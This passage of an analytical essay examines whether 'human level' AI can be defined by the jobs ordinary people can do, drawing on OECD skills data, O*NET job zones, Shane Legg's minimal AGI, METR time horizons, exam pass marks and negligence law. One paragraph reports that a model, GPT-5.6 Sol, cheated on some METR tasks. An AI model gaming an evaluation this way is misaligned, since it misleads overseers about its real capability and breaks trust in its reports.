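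| Level | Score | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | under 176 | 8.9% | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 176 to 225 | 17.1% | 16.3% | 21.5% |
| 2 | 226 to 275 | 31.4% | 30.6% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 276 to 325 | 30.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 326 to 375 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 5.0% (326 and above) |
| 5 | 376 and above | 1.1% | 1.7% | no such level |

Adults below Level 1 in literacy can tell whether a sentence makes sense and can usually read a short, simple paragraph. At Level 1, they can find a piece of information on a single page when the question points to it fairly clearly. At Level 4, they can work through long, dense texts on unfamiliar subjects and judge how well the evidence supports a claim. In problem solving, people at Level 1 can handle a simple problem with one stated goal and a few steps, and people at Level 4 can cope with a badly defined problem that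 changes unexpectedly while they work on it.

The two lowest rows add up to 26 per cent of adults with low literacy, 25 per cent with low numeracy and 29 per cent with low problem-solving skills. The share with low literacy is 10 per cent in Japan but 53 per cent in Chile.

People who are weak in one skill tend to be weak in others. According to the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 31 per cent of adults score at or below Level 1 in literacy, numeracy or both. The report puts 26 per cent of adults at that level in literacy and 25 per cent in numeracy, so about 20 per cent must be low in both (26 + 25 − 31). If the two skills were unrelated, about 6.5 per cent would be (26 per cent of 25 per cent). The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18 per cent lack basic proficiency in all three skills tested, which are literacy, numeracy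 and adaptive problem solving.

The survey doesn't show that a fifth of adults lack general intelligence, because a lack of schooling can lower both literacy and numeracy scores. People acquire these skills largely through formal education, according to the OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults*. In literacy, adults with a degree or similar qualification scored 33 points higher on average than those who stopped after upper secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who had not finished it. The averages don't show how much of these gaps came from schooling and how much from abilities people already had.

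Language is another cause of low scores. Some people could not take the test because they did not know the language of the country. The OECD gave them a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages and estimated their scores from their background. Almost all the estimates were at the bottom of the scale, although 31 per cent of these people had at least a post-secondary qualification, and in Finland and Estonia more than half did. An engineer who moved to Finland last year may be unable to read a Finnish safety notice and still be a good engineer. However, these people account for only 1.6 of the 31 percentage points, so language barriers this severe explain little of the total.

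People with low scores can still hold jobs. About seven in ten adults with low literacy or numeracy are employed or looking for a job, compared with eight in ten of those with medium skills. The lower-skilled group earns about $5 an hour less on average. The survey therefore supports a limited claim about the range of jobs people can do: many adults would struggle with jobs involving long documents or complicated figures unless they first improved their basic skills.

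### How many jobs could one person learn?

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database groups the occupations in the American economy into five job zones by how much preparation they usually require. Preparation includes vocational courses, apprenticeships, training at work and experience in related jobs. Even an adult who did nothing but train for 40 years would have time to learn only a limited number of occupations from each zone.

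| Job zone | Usual preparation | Examples | Occupations that fit into 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | up to 3 months | dishwasher, barista | 160 or more |
| Two | 3 months to 1 year | bank teller, security guard | 40 to 160 |
| Three | 1 to 2 years | electrician, barber | 20 to 40 |
| Four | 2 to 4 years | graphic designer, cost estimator | 10 to 20 |
| Five | more than 4 years | lawyer, pharmacist | fewer than 10 |

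Nilsson's employment test used a list of about 1,500 jobs, so "most" of them means more than about 750. To learn that many in 40 years, a person would have to master a new job about every 19 days. Dishwashing might take less time than that to learn, but an electrician's work takes at least a year.

A rough estimate of breadth needs more assumptions, because the zones are wide and O*NET does not record how long a particular person would take. Suppose that:

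- 75 of the 1,500 jobs (5 per cent) need only a short demonstration
- another 150 jobs (10 per cent) take one month each
- the easiest of the remaining jobs take six months each
- the adult already has one skilled occupation of her own
- she trains full time, learns each job separately, succeeds every time and forgets nothing.

The first two figures are assumptions, not O*NET's results, and they are probably generous, since only a small fraction of O*NET's occupations are in Zone One. At the start she can do 76 jobs, her own and the 75 that need only a demonstration. A month of training adds one more. After ten years she has learned 120 of the month-long jobs, which brings her to 196. In 40 years she can learn all 150 month-long jobs in the first 150 months and 55 of the six-month jobs in the other 330. She can then do 76 + 150 + 55 = 281 jobs.

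| Time spent training | Jobs she can do, all added together | Jobs she could do if she had picked just one to learn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 (5%) | 76 (5%) |
| 1 month | 77 (5%) | any of 226 (15%) |
| 10 years | 196 (13%) | nearly any |
| 40 years | 281 (19%) | nearly any |

The last two columns differ because being able to learn any one of many jobs is not the same as being able to do all of them. With ten years to prepare, an adult with the necessary talent could become an electrician, a lawyer or a pharmacist, but she could not become all three in that time and also learn several hundred other trades. Only the middle column measures breadth in the sense the job standard requires.

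The least realistic assumption is that she learns each job separately. A carpenter already has some of the skills needed for cabinetmaking, and a waiter already knows much of what a barista does. If such overlap halved all her training times, she would reach 361 jobs in 40 years, or 24 per cent. To reach 751, she would have to learn 525 of the six-month jobs. Without overlap, these and the shorter jobs would take about 275 years, so overlap would have to save about 85 per cent of her training time to fit them into 40. Forgetting would reduce the number of jobs she could do, since few people who trained as bank tellers 30 years ago could do the job now without retraining.

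Counting workers instead of occupations improves her score, because some of the simplest jobs employ very large numbers of people. Suppose the 225 easiest jobs employ 35 per cent of all workers, and the 55 six-month jobs she chooses for their large workforces employ another 20 per cent. She then covers at least 55 per cent of workers and passes the job standard. These percentages are invented, but they are consistent with the preparation times. So the strong version of premise 3, that every human being fails, may be false if we count workers.

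The modest version is much safer, because almost nobody spends 40 years learning one easy job after another. The nurse who has spent her career in nursing can do far fewer than half of all occupations. The occupations she can do probably also employ fewer than half of all workers, unless most people work in jobs that can be learned from a demonstration, which is hard to believe of any modern economy.

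### Why people cannot do a job

The calculation supports the premise that competent people cannot do most jobs, but it doesn't explain why a particular person cannot do a particular job. A pharmacist who moves abroad may lose the right to practise even though she knows as much as before. A roofer with a damaged knee may no longer be able to climb a ladder. Someone who could learn bookkeeping in a few months may never do so because the course costs too much or because nobody else can look after her children.

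Breadth doesn't measure intelligence, because a change in licensing law, a successful operation or the opening of a nursery would increase the breadth of these people without making them more intelligent. The preparation times have the same weakness, since they describe how people usually enter an occupation, which may take longer than learning the work. If employers began to require a degree for a job that people used to learn in six months, the job would move to a higher zone and everyone's estimated breadth would fall, even though the work would be no harder.

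Differences in output within a job have several causes too. Intelligence tests predict some of the variation, but a slow bookkeeper may be tired, badly trained, bored or working with old software. Hunter and colleagues' corrections remove the effects of unreliable measurement and selective hiring, but not the effects of these other causes.

Two adults can also have the same breadth for very different reasons. Suppose each can do 76 of the 1,500 jobs. One has never had a chance to train for anything else and would learn a new job in weeks. The other has had years of patient teaching in a dozen other trades and could not learn any of them. Most people would say the first has more general intelligence, although both score 5 per cent.

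## Is reliable minimum competence all that the standard asks?

Most bookkeepers are not outstanding, and their employers only need the accounts to be right every month, or close enough that somebody can find the mistake. A defender of the job standard can reply to the exclusion argument by asking the same of machines. In this minimum-competence reply, "human level" in a job means the dependable, adequate performance that ordinary workers achieve all the time, so neither a machine nor a person has to match the best in the trade.

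The reply fits Nilsson's employment test, which required only that programs do jobs acceptably. It also avoids the odd conclusion that most of the researchers O'Boyle and Aguinis studied cannot do research at human level because they published less than the average. Under this reply, the required level in each job, m(j), is what an employer would tolerate for years, so occasional brilliance is not enough. A program that produces superb accounts one day and invents a customer the next couldn't keep a bookkeeping job, even though it has shown more talent than most bookkeepers.

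### Legg's minimal AGI

Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, sets the bar at about this level. In a Google DeepMind podcast interview with Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as a machine that can do at least the mental tasks that people typically can. He uses the exclusion argument to decide where the bar should go. With a lower bar, the machine would fail at things we expect of people, and with a much higher one, many people would fail, although we think they have general intelligence.

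Legg places full AGI above minimal AGI. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Superintelligence is the level beyond that, and he has tried several times to define it without being satisfied. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. In December 2025 he thought that AI systems still fell short of the minimum because they were poor at reasoning about pictures and at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. For example, a system might pick the nearer of two cars as the bigger one because it takes up more of the image.

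Legg proposes a test in two stages. The machine first attempts thousands of tasks on which the testers know how people typically perform, and it fails the test if it falls short on any of them. Then a team gets a month or two to look inside the machine and search for any cognitive task that people can typically do but the machine can't. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that the machine is AGI for most practical purposes.

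None of this mentions pay, and Legg considers making a million dollars too narrow a test. He gives defenders of the job standard a model for their reply, but he does not defend the standard.

### Did Legg lower the bar?

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of moving the goalposts. Legg had just written on social media that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Eighteen months earlier, Marcus had offered his own definition, which required resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond that of human intelligence. Marcus recalls no controversy when he asked Legg about that definition, and he thinks Legg's newer wording requires much less.

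Marcus compares AGI to a calculator. People are bad at long multiplication, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the best human at it, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time. He wants an AGI to do what people ask of it, and to recognize and decline what it cannot do.

The calculator example shows what we want from tools, which differs from what intelligence requires. The nurse from the exclusion argument may be very bad at long multiplication and still have general intelligence. Marcus's demand that a machine know its limits is more relevant, because ordinary competence includes knowing one's limits. A nurse who is unsure of a dose asks the pharmacist, which is partly why a ward can rely on her.

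Marcus's own criteria for AGI also have a problem, because a definition that required all of them would exclude most of humanity. The criteria were five tasks in a bet he had earlier offered Elon Musk on when AGI would arrive, and he acknowledges that two of them were beyond ordinary untrained people.

Legg did change his approach, though over a longer period than Marcus describes. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In outline, their measure was:

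intelligence = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × the agent's success in it)

The 2007 measure gave more weight to simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program could describe. But the length of the program depends on which computer runs it, and the theory doesn't specify a computer. In an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg says he came to see human intelligence in a human-like environment as the natural way to fill this gap. He thereby added a human bar to a measure that had no pass mark.

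In that interview, Legg already describes the bar as what people can typically do and proposes searching for failures. Marcus has a better case about reliability, which Legg's 2023 sentence did not mention. By 2025, Legg was asking for a machine that is "no longer failing in ways that we would find surprising" in a person, and a machine that failed at random would not meet that standard.

### Why adequate work has to be dependable

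Suppose that closing the month's accounts takes 20 steps, and each depends on the one before. If the bookkeeper enters an invoice wrongly, the totals, the tax and the final report will all be wrong. If she has the same chance of getting each step right, and mistakes are independent of one another, then:

chance of finishing correctly = (chance of getting one step right)^(number of steps)

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
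|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A bookkeeper who scores 95 per cent on a test of single steps looks almost as good as one who scores 99. But over the whole job, the first closes the accounts correctly in about four months out of twelve, and the second in about ten. A similar problem seems to have held machines back. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents (programs that carry out a series of actions on their own) often struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for each one.

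The formula leaves out the correction of mistakes. If the weaker bookkeeper notices and corrects four in five of her mistakes, only 1 per cent of her steps stay wrong, and she finishes correctly 82 per cent of the time. People constantly rely on correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure of task length, attributes the growth in models' abilities mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

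Mistakes may also have a common cause. The bookkeeper might go wrong only when a client pays in foreign currency, which happens one month in twenty. Her average success per step could still be 95 per cent, but an employer could rely on her completely for the rest of the work and give the foreign payments to someone else.

### What METR's time horizons show

METR tests models mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance. When a model succeeds, it is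 usually several times faster than a person.

The table shows recent values that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026. The last two columns give the 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Interval for 50% | Interval for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 6.0 | 2.7 to 10.4 h | 21 to 105 min |
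| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 5.4 | 3.3 to 13.6 h | 32 to 132 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 10.3 | 5.3 to 60.6 h | 27 to 170 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 6.4 h | 90 min | 4.3 | 3.9 to 11.6 h | 52 to 159 min |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 6.3 | 3.1 to 12.8 h | 24 to 109 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h | 5.6 | 8.5 to 55.1 h | 1.6 to 6.7 h |

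The gap is not new. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. But a steady ratio doesn't mean that models are as unreliable as ever, because both horizons have grown. The simple form of METR's curve makes this clearer:

chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (50% horizon ÷ length of task)^k

Each model's two horizons determine k, which is about 0.8 for Mythos Preview. The curve gives Claude Opus 4.5 about a 77 per cent chance of success on tasks that take a person an hour, and Mythos Preview about 91 per cent. The failure rate on these tasks fell by more than half in roughly five months.

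An employer would still want more than 80 per cent success. The same curve puts Mythos Preview's 90 per cent horizon at about 68 minutes and its 99 per cent horizon at about three and a half minutes. The 99 per cent figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish one because estimating it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution. It reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, contrary to what the simple curve assumes.

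The gap between the two horizons also does not show that a model succeeds and fails at random on the same task. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability was therefore consistent failure on particular tasks, like the bookkeeper's trouble with foreign currency.

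The gap also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. METR calculates the human time for most tasks from successful attempts only, so an 80 per cent horizon of three hours doesn't measure how often the professionals failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would have a larger effect, multiplying or dividing the horizons by 2.3. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon could then be anything from about 80 minutes to 7 hours. The doubling time of the horizons barely changes.

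Measurement became harder after Mythos Preview because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports a 50 per cent horizon of about 11 hours if the runs with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR endorsed none of the three figures and gave no 80 per cent figure. Only the first way of counting makes sense for the minimum-competence reply, since a bookkeeper who balances the books with an invented payment has not done the job.

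By November METR had longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse at tasks that called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The failure to design useful evaluations matters if we compare models with METR's researchers, but it matters much less for Legg's bar, because a typical person could not design one either.

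Models also do worse in ordinary work than their general test scores predict. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate that models reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Their test scores would predict the same success rate on tasks 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes newcomers, and someone who already knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

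### Dependable when conditions change

Marcus and his co-authors Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro think "general" originally meant robust in new conditions. In their 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues, they argue that researchers introduced the term AGI for systems that stay competent across many environments and apply what they know to new ones. A high score on a fixed set of tasks is not enough, because a system can earn it with a method that works only on tasks of that kind. They cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason about people.

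They also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable various news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to classify the source confidently anyway. A test that counted only correct verdicts would not detect this difference. It matters a great deal in a job, because an employer can do something about a missing receipt only if the bookkeeper reports it instead of guessing the amount.

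Their argument strengthens the minimum-competence reply more than it undermines it. Two bookkeepers might each have got 99 per cent of last year's invoices right. In January the government changes the sales tax. One reads the notice and adjusts, and the other applies the old rate to every invoice until somebody complains. Only the first is adequate, because taxes, software and customers change in any job that lasts, but an employer could not have distinguished the two by last year's scores.

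Some of what they say about current systems is now out of date. They wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning. Within months, METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete about half of well-specified software tasks that take a person 17 hours, which requires keeping to a goal through a long series of steps. Their claim that models lack persistent goals is now plausible only for goals that last beyond a single task. Their claim that models can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most occupations rests on studies from 2023, which could not have tested the models of 2026.

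Other claims have held up better. One is that models depend on people to set tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses its own models for research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that human researchers were still in control in November 2026 and that much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Naam's figures and METR's judgement tasks both support the claim that models are less dependable outside tidy tests.

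Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite small productivity gains and the low share of firms that report meaningful returns from AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so returns could be low at first even if the machines were very capable.

### A lower level does not mean fewer jobs

Dependability makes someone a better nurse or bookkeeper, but it doesn't make a nurse an electrician. Suppose we score Amina, the villager who can nurse and keep books, from 0 to 100 in each of the village's five jobs, and customers won't pay for work that scores below 50.

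| Level required | Nursing (70) | Bookkeeping (60) | Cooking (20) | Wiring (5) | Translating (0) | Jobs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, among the best | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| 65, better than most | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| 50, adequate | yes | yes | no | no | no | 2 |
| 15, unusable | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |

Lowering the required level from excellent to adequate lets Amina pass in the two jobs she knows. She would pass in three of the five, a majority, only if the level were so low that it allowed cooking nobody would eat. The minimum-competence reply changes the level required in each job, but the exclusion argument is about the number of jobs. The estimate that an adult could learn about 281 of 1,500 occupations in 40 years already assumed only adequacy, because it used the preparation people normally need to enter each job. Even so, 281 is far short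 of 750, which is half of the occupations.

To rescue the standard, its defenders must also change something else. They could require fewer jobs. If 5 per cent of occupations were enough, the adult in that estimate would pass without learning anything new. But so would a collection of 75 narrow programs, each doing a different simple job, and the requirement to do "most" work was meant to exclude such collections.

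They could count only common tasks, as Legg does. Most people can read a notice, plan a journey or learn the rules of a newly invented card game, but most cannot wire a house, so wiring would be excluded, along with much other skilled work. A machine could then meet Legg's definition without being able to do any skilled trade, so the result would no longer be a job standard.

Legg's test also excludes more people than he intends. Suppose a test has 20 tasks, each of which 95 per cent of adults can do. If the abilities were unrelated, only 36 per cent of adults could do all 20. With 1,000 tasks that 99 per cent can do, only about one adult in 23,000 could do them all. The true shares would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But almost everyone has some gap, such as colour blindness or a poor memory for faces, and a team with two months and full access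 would find it. Requiring a machine to have no gaps again holds it to the standard of a composite human, this time one made of common abilities instead of rare ones. Legg could avoid this by allowing the machine as many gaps as a typical person has.

A defender's remaining option is to allow for time to learn, by comparing the machine with a median person trained for the job. If the machine must already be trained for all the jobs at once, it has to match hundreds of median people, each with a different trade, and no single person could pass. The standard could instead require that the machine would become adequate at any one of most jobs if it had the training a person gets. The nurse probably passes this version, since she could have become an electrician instead, while a chess program fails.

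The median person is less certain to pass. In the OECD's survey, the median adult reads at Level 2, and people do not cope well with long, dense texts until Level 4, so she might not get through law school. But she needs to manage only a little more than half of all occupations, and many of those don't require such texts. Of the three changes, this one comes closest to including competent people while keeping narrow systems out. It does so by replacing the job standard's test of what work someone can do now with a test of what work they can learn.

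### Failures that would surprise us in a person

Legg's remark about surprising failures is less strict than his test. We expect everyone to have a few weaknesses, so we aren't surprised when a capable colleague confuses left and right, but a machine that did the same would fail his test for that alone.

How surprising a mistake is also depends on who makes it. A wrong dose is surprising from a pharmacist but not from her teenage son. Frequency matters too. If a careful driver ran a red light once in ten years, we would call it a lapse, but if she did it every week, we would doubt that she could drive. A single strange answer from a machine is therefore weak evidence of incompetence until someone has counted how often the machine gives such answers and how often people do.

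People's failures can be odd too, but we are used to them. The same optical illusions fool nearly everyone. Someone who can do algebra may walk into the kitchen and forget why she went there. An observer who had never met a human might take that as proof that she could not really think. A machine could make fewer mistakes than a person and still surprise us more, because its mistakes are unfamiliar.

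Still, an employer has reason to care whether a worker's mistakes are surprising. If two totals differ by a multiple of nine, an experienced bookkeeper suspects that she has swapped two digits, because people often do that and the swap always leaves such a difference. Her firm's checks catch the mistakes people usually make, but they may not catch a machine that invents a customer and a matching payment, since the totals will still agree. An employer would have good reason to check the machine's work differently, even if it made fewer mistakes than she did. The need for different checks would not by itself show that the machine lacked general intelligence, because a mind that works differently from ours could be expected to make different mistakes.

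## How do professions and the law set a minimum level of competence?

The minimum-competence reply depends on someone deciding what level of competence is enough. In the previous section, the required level in a job was whatever an employer would tolerate for years, which nobody can write down in advance. Examiners and judges have to be more exact, because they decide whether a particular person may work as a nurse or whether a particular driver must pay for a crash.

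### The borderline candidate

Many licensing examiners set the pass mark with the Angoff method, which takes its name from the American psychologist William Angoff. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The examiners assemble a panel of judges.
2. Each judge imagines a minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
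3. For each question, the judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
4. The judge adds up the estimates.
5. The examiners average the judges' totals, and the result is the pass mark.

Here is an invented nursing exam with four questions and three judges.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a temperature chart | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Calculate a dose | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
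| Notice that two drugs conflict | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Recognise an early infection | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Judge A's estimates and the average of all three judges' estimates both give a pass mark of 2.8 out of 4, so a candidate must answer three questions correctly to pass. If Judge B had set the mark alone, a candidate would need all four.

The total of 2.8 is the average score that a large group of minimally competent candidates would get, though any one of them may do better or worse. If Judge A's estimates are right and the answers are independent, such a candidate has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least three right, so about a third of the people who only just deserve a licence would fail. With a hundred questions, a candidate exactly on the borderline would still pass only about half the time, but anyone clearly above it would rarely fail by chance.

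The minimally competent candidate is expected to lose 1.2 marks out of 4, and it doesn't matter where they lose them. This standard is more forgiving than Legg's test for minimal AGI, which a machine fails if it falls short on a single task. The drawback is that a candidate who cannot calculate doses at all may pass by doing well on everything else.

The Angoff method also differs from marking on a curve, in which a candidate's result depends on how the others did. *Standard setting* compared the two methods on the same 78 candidates. All of them passed under the Angoff method, but only 66 passed when the pass mark was set one standard deviation below the average, a cut-off the researchers admit was arbitrary. A curve can fail the weakest candidates even when everyone in that year is competent, much as a standard of average output would fail many good researchers.

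### How far the judges disagree

The pass mark depends on how judges imagine a candidate who is only just competent, so two judges can disagree about it without either being wrong. *Standard setting in Australian medical schools* compares how nine schools rated exam questions. Four schools arrived at a pass mark of 50 per cent, one at 55 and four at 60, so a student who scored 57 per cent would pass at five schools and fail at the other four. The schools' ratings of individual questions were only weakly to moderately correlated, at about 0.4 to 0.6. Some schools used other methods, which may account for part of the difference.

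The seven clinicians who set the Angoff mark for the 78 candidates seem to have agreed much better, with a reliability of 0.82 (where 1 is perfect), though this figure describes the average of all seven. The standard formula for averages implies a reliability of only about 0.39 for one clinician. Individual judges can therefore disagree a good deal while a panel's average stays fairly stable.

Researchers disagree about how large the panel needs to be. Shulruf and colleagues report recommendations of between 5 and 30 judges, but also cite a study that found examiners would need at least 87 randomly chosen judges to be 95 per cent sure of coming within one question of the right mark. In the 4,900 panels that Shulruf's team simulated, about 15 judges with mixed expertise were enough for all but short exams.

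However, the simulation had a true pass mark built into it, and the judges' errors were scattered around that mark. Real examiners have no such mark to check against. The simulation shows that averaging removes random errors, but not that real judges are all trying to estimate the same thing. Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy in the simulation, because how closely the judges on a panel agreed explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in how near they came to the true mark.

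A panel could set a pass mark for a machine in the same way, but it would have to add questions that no human candidate needs, because exams for people take ordinary human understanding for granted, as Davis pointed out. For example, the panel might ask whether a patient who has left the ward can still be in the bed.

### The ordinary skilled practitioner

When a patient claims that a doctor was negligent, English courts start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a 1957 case. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995) quotes what Mr Justice McNair told the jury. He said that someone whose work takes special skill should be compared with "the ordinary skilled man exercising and professing to have that special skill", not with the man on top of a Clapham omnibus, the lawyers' traditional figure for an ordinary member of the public. Such a person does not need the highest expert skill.

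McNair's direction specifies a reference group, the people whose performance counts as human level. Comparing a surgeon with all adults would set the standard far too low, and comparing her with the best surgeon in the country would make nearly every surgeon negligent.

Courts also allow for disagreement among experts. In cases of diagnosis and treatment, they ask whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *Invitation to treat* (2023). If half of competent surgeons would operate and the other half would wait, a surgeon may do either. An Angoff panel would average the two opinions, which makes sense for setting a pass mark but not for deciding whether to operate. The legal test suits machines too, because a program isn't shown to be incompetent by choosing a treatment that only a respectable minority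 of doctors supports.

### Why a learner gets no allowance

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Mrs Weston had lost control of the car and injured Mr Nettleship, who had agreed to teach her. The court rejected her argument that he knew she was a beginner and could not expect her to drive like an experienced motorist.

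Lord Justice Jackson explains the reasoning in the Court of Appeal's *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017). It is harsh to hold people liable for something they could not help, but everyone else on the road is entitled to expect a certain level of care, and a pedestrian's injuries are no less serious because the driver was new. The law does allow for characteristics that nobody could ignore, such as being a child or being blind. Jackson calls the result an imperfect compromise.

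The case concerned a junior doctor, aged 25, who saw a feverish one-year-old girl at about five in the morning. The doctor did not find out that the child's rolling eyes had prompted the parents to call for help. She sent the girl home, and the infection caused permanent brain damage. The trial judge thought that only a more experienced doctor could be expected to uncover the reason for the call. The appeal judges disagreed, because taking a patient's history is a basic skill for hospital doctors at every level. They judged her by the post she filled, without lowering the standard for her inexperience or raising it for her six months in a children's department.

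From 1986, Australian judges held a learner driver to a lower standard than other drivers when the injured person was the passenger supervising the drive. The High Court of Australia ended this in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Chief Justice Gleeson observed that four judges in the lower courts had applied the standard of a prudent but inexperienced driver to the same accident and reached four different results. He did not show that judges would agree more often under the ordinary standard, but they would no longer have to estimate how much of the accident was due to inexperience.

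If we apply the same reasoning to machines, a firm that uses a program as its bookkeeper cannot excuse the program's mistakes by pointing out that the technology is new. It also should not matter that the program is brilliant at something else. But we can learn little about a mind from such a verdict. Mrs Weston fell below the standard because she had not finished learning to drive, and nobody would conclude that she was unintelligent or unable to learn.

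### The careful and competent driver

Self-driving vehicles are the clearest case of lawmakers holding a machine to a human minimum. Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to publish principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same words.

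The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) explains why officials chose this level. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver.

The average driver is a flawed benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose that 90 drivers in a town each crash once every million miles, and 10 reckless drivers each crash 11 times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles. A vehicle that crashed 1.8 times per million miles would be safer than the average driver but still nearly twice as dangerous as 90 per cent of the drivers.

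Officials consider a standard of perfection, with no collisions at all, unrealistic, partly because automated vehicles will share the road with people and may behave in ways those people don't expect. There is no agreed definition of a standard between competence and perfection. When the Department for Transport asked what driving at that level would look like, many answers described ordinary careful driving. Officials also feared that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already prevent deaths, and would add to what the international rules require of manufacturers.

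They also decided against a numerical target, because serious crashes are too rare to count before a vehicle is on the road. If careful drivers had one serious crash every 10 million miles, a fleet would need to cover about 30 million miles without one before its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it was at least as safe. No fleet operates on that scale in Britain. The draft therefore consists of ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, which examiners can test in simulation, on tracks and on roads.

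This makes the standard easier to apply but leaves it rather vague. In an earlier consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported the "careful and competent" level and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious standard and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Most people with a licence probably couldn't meet that standard, so the phrase may mean quite different levels of competence in different countries.

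The principles were not yet in force in late 2026. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that officials still had to analyse the responses. techUK, a trade body, supports the level the government proposed.

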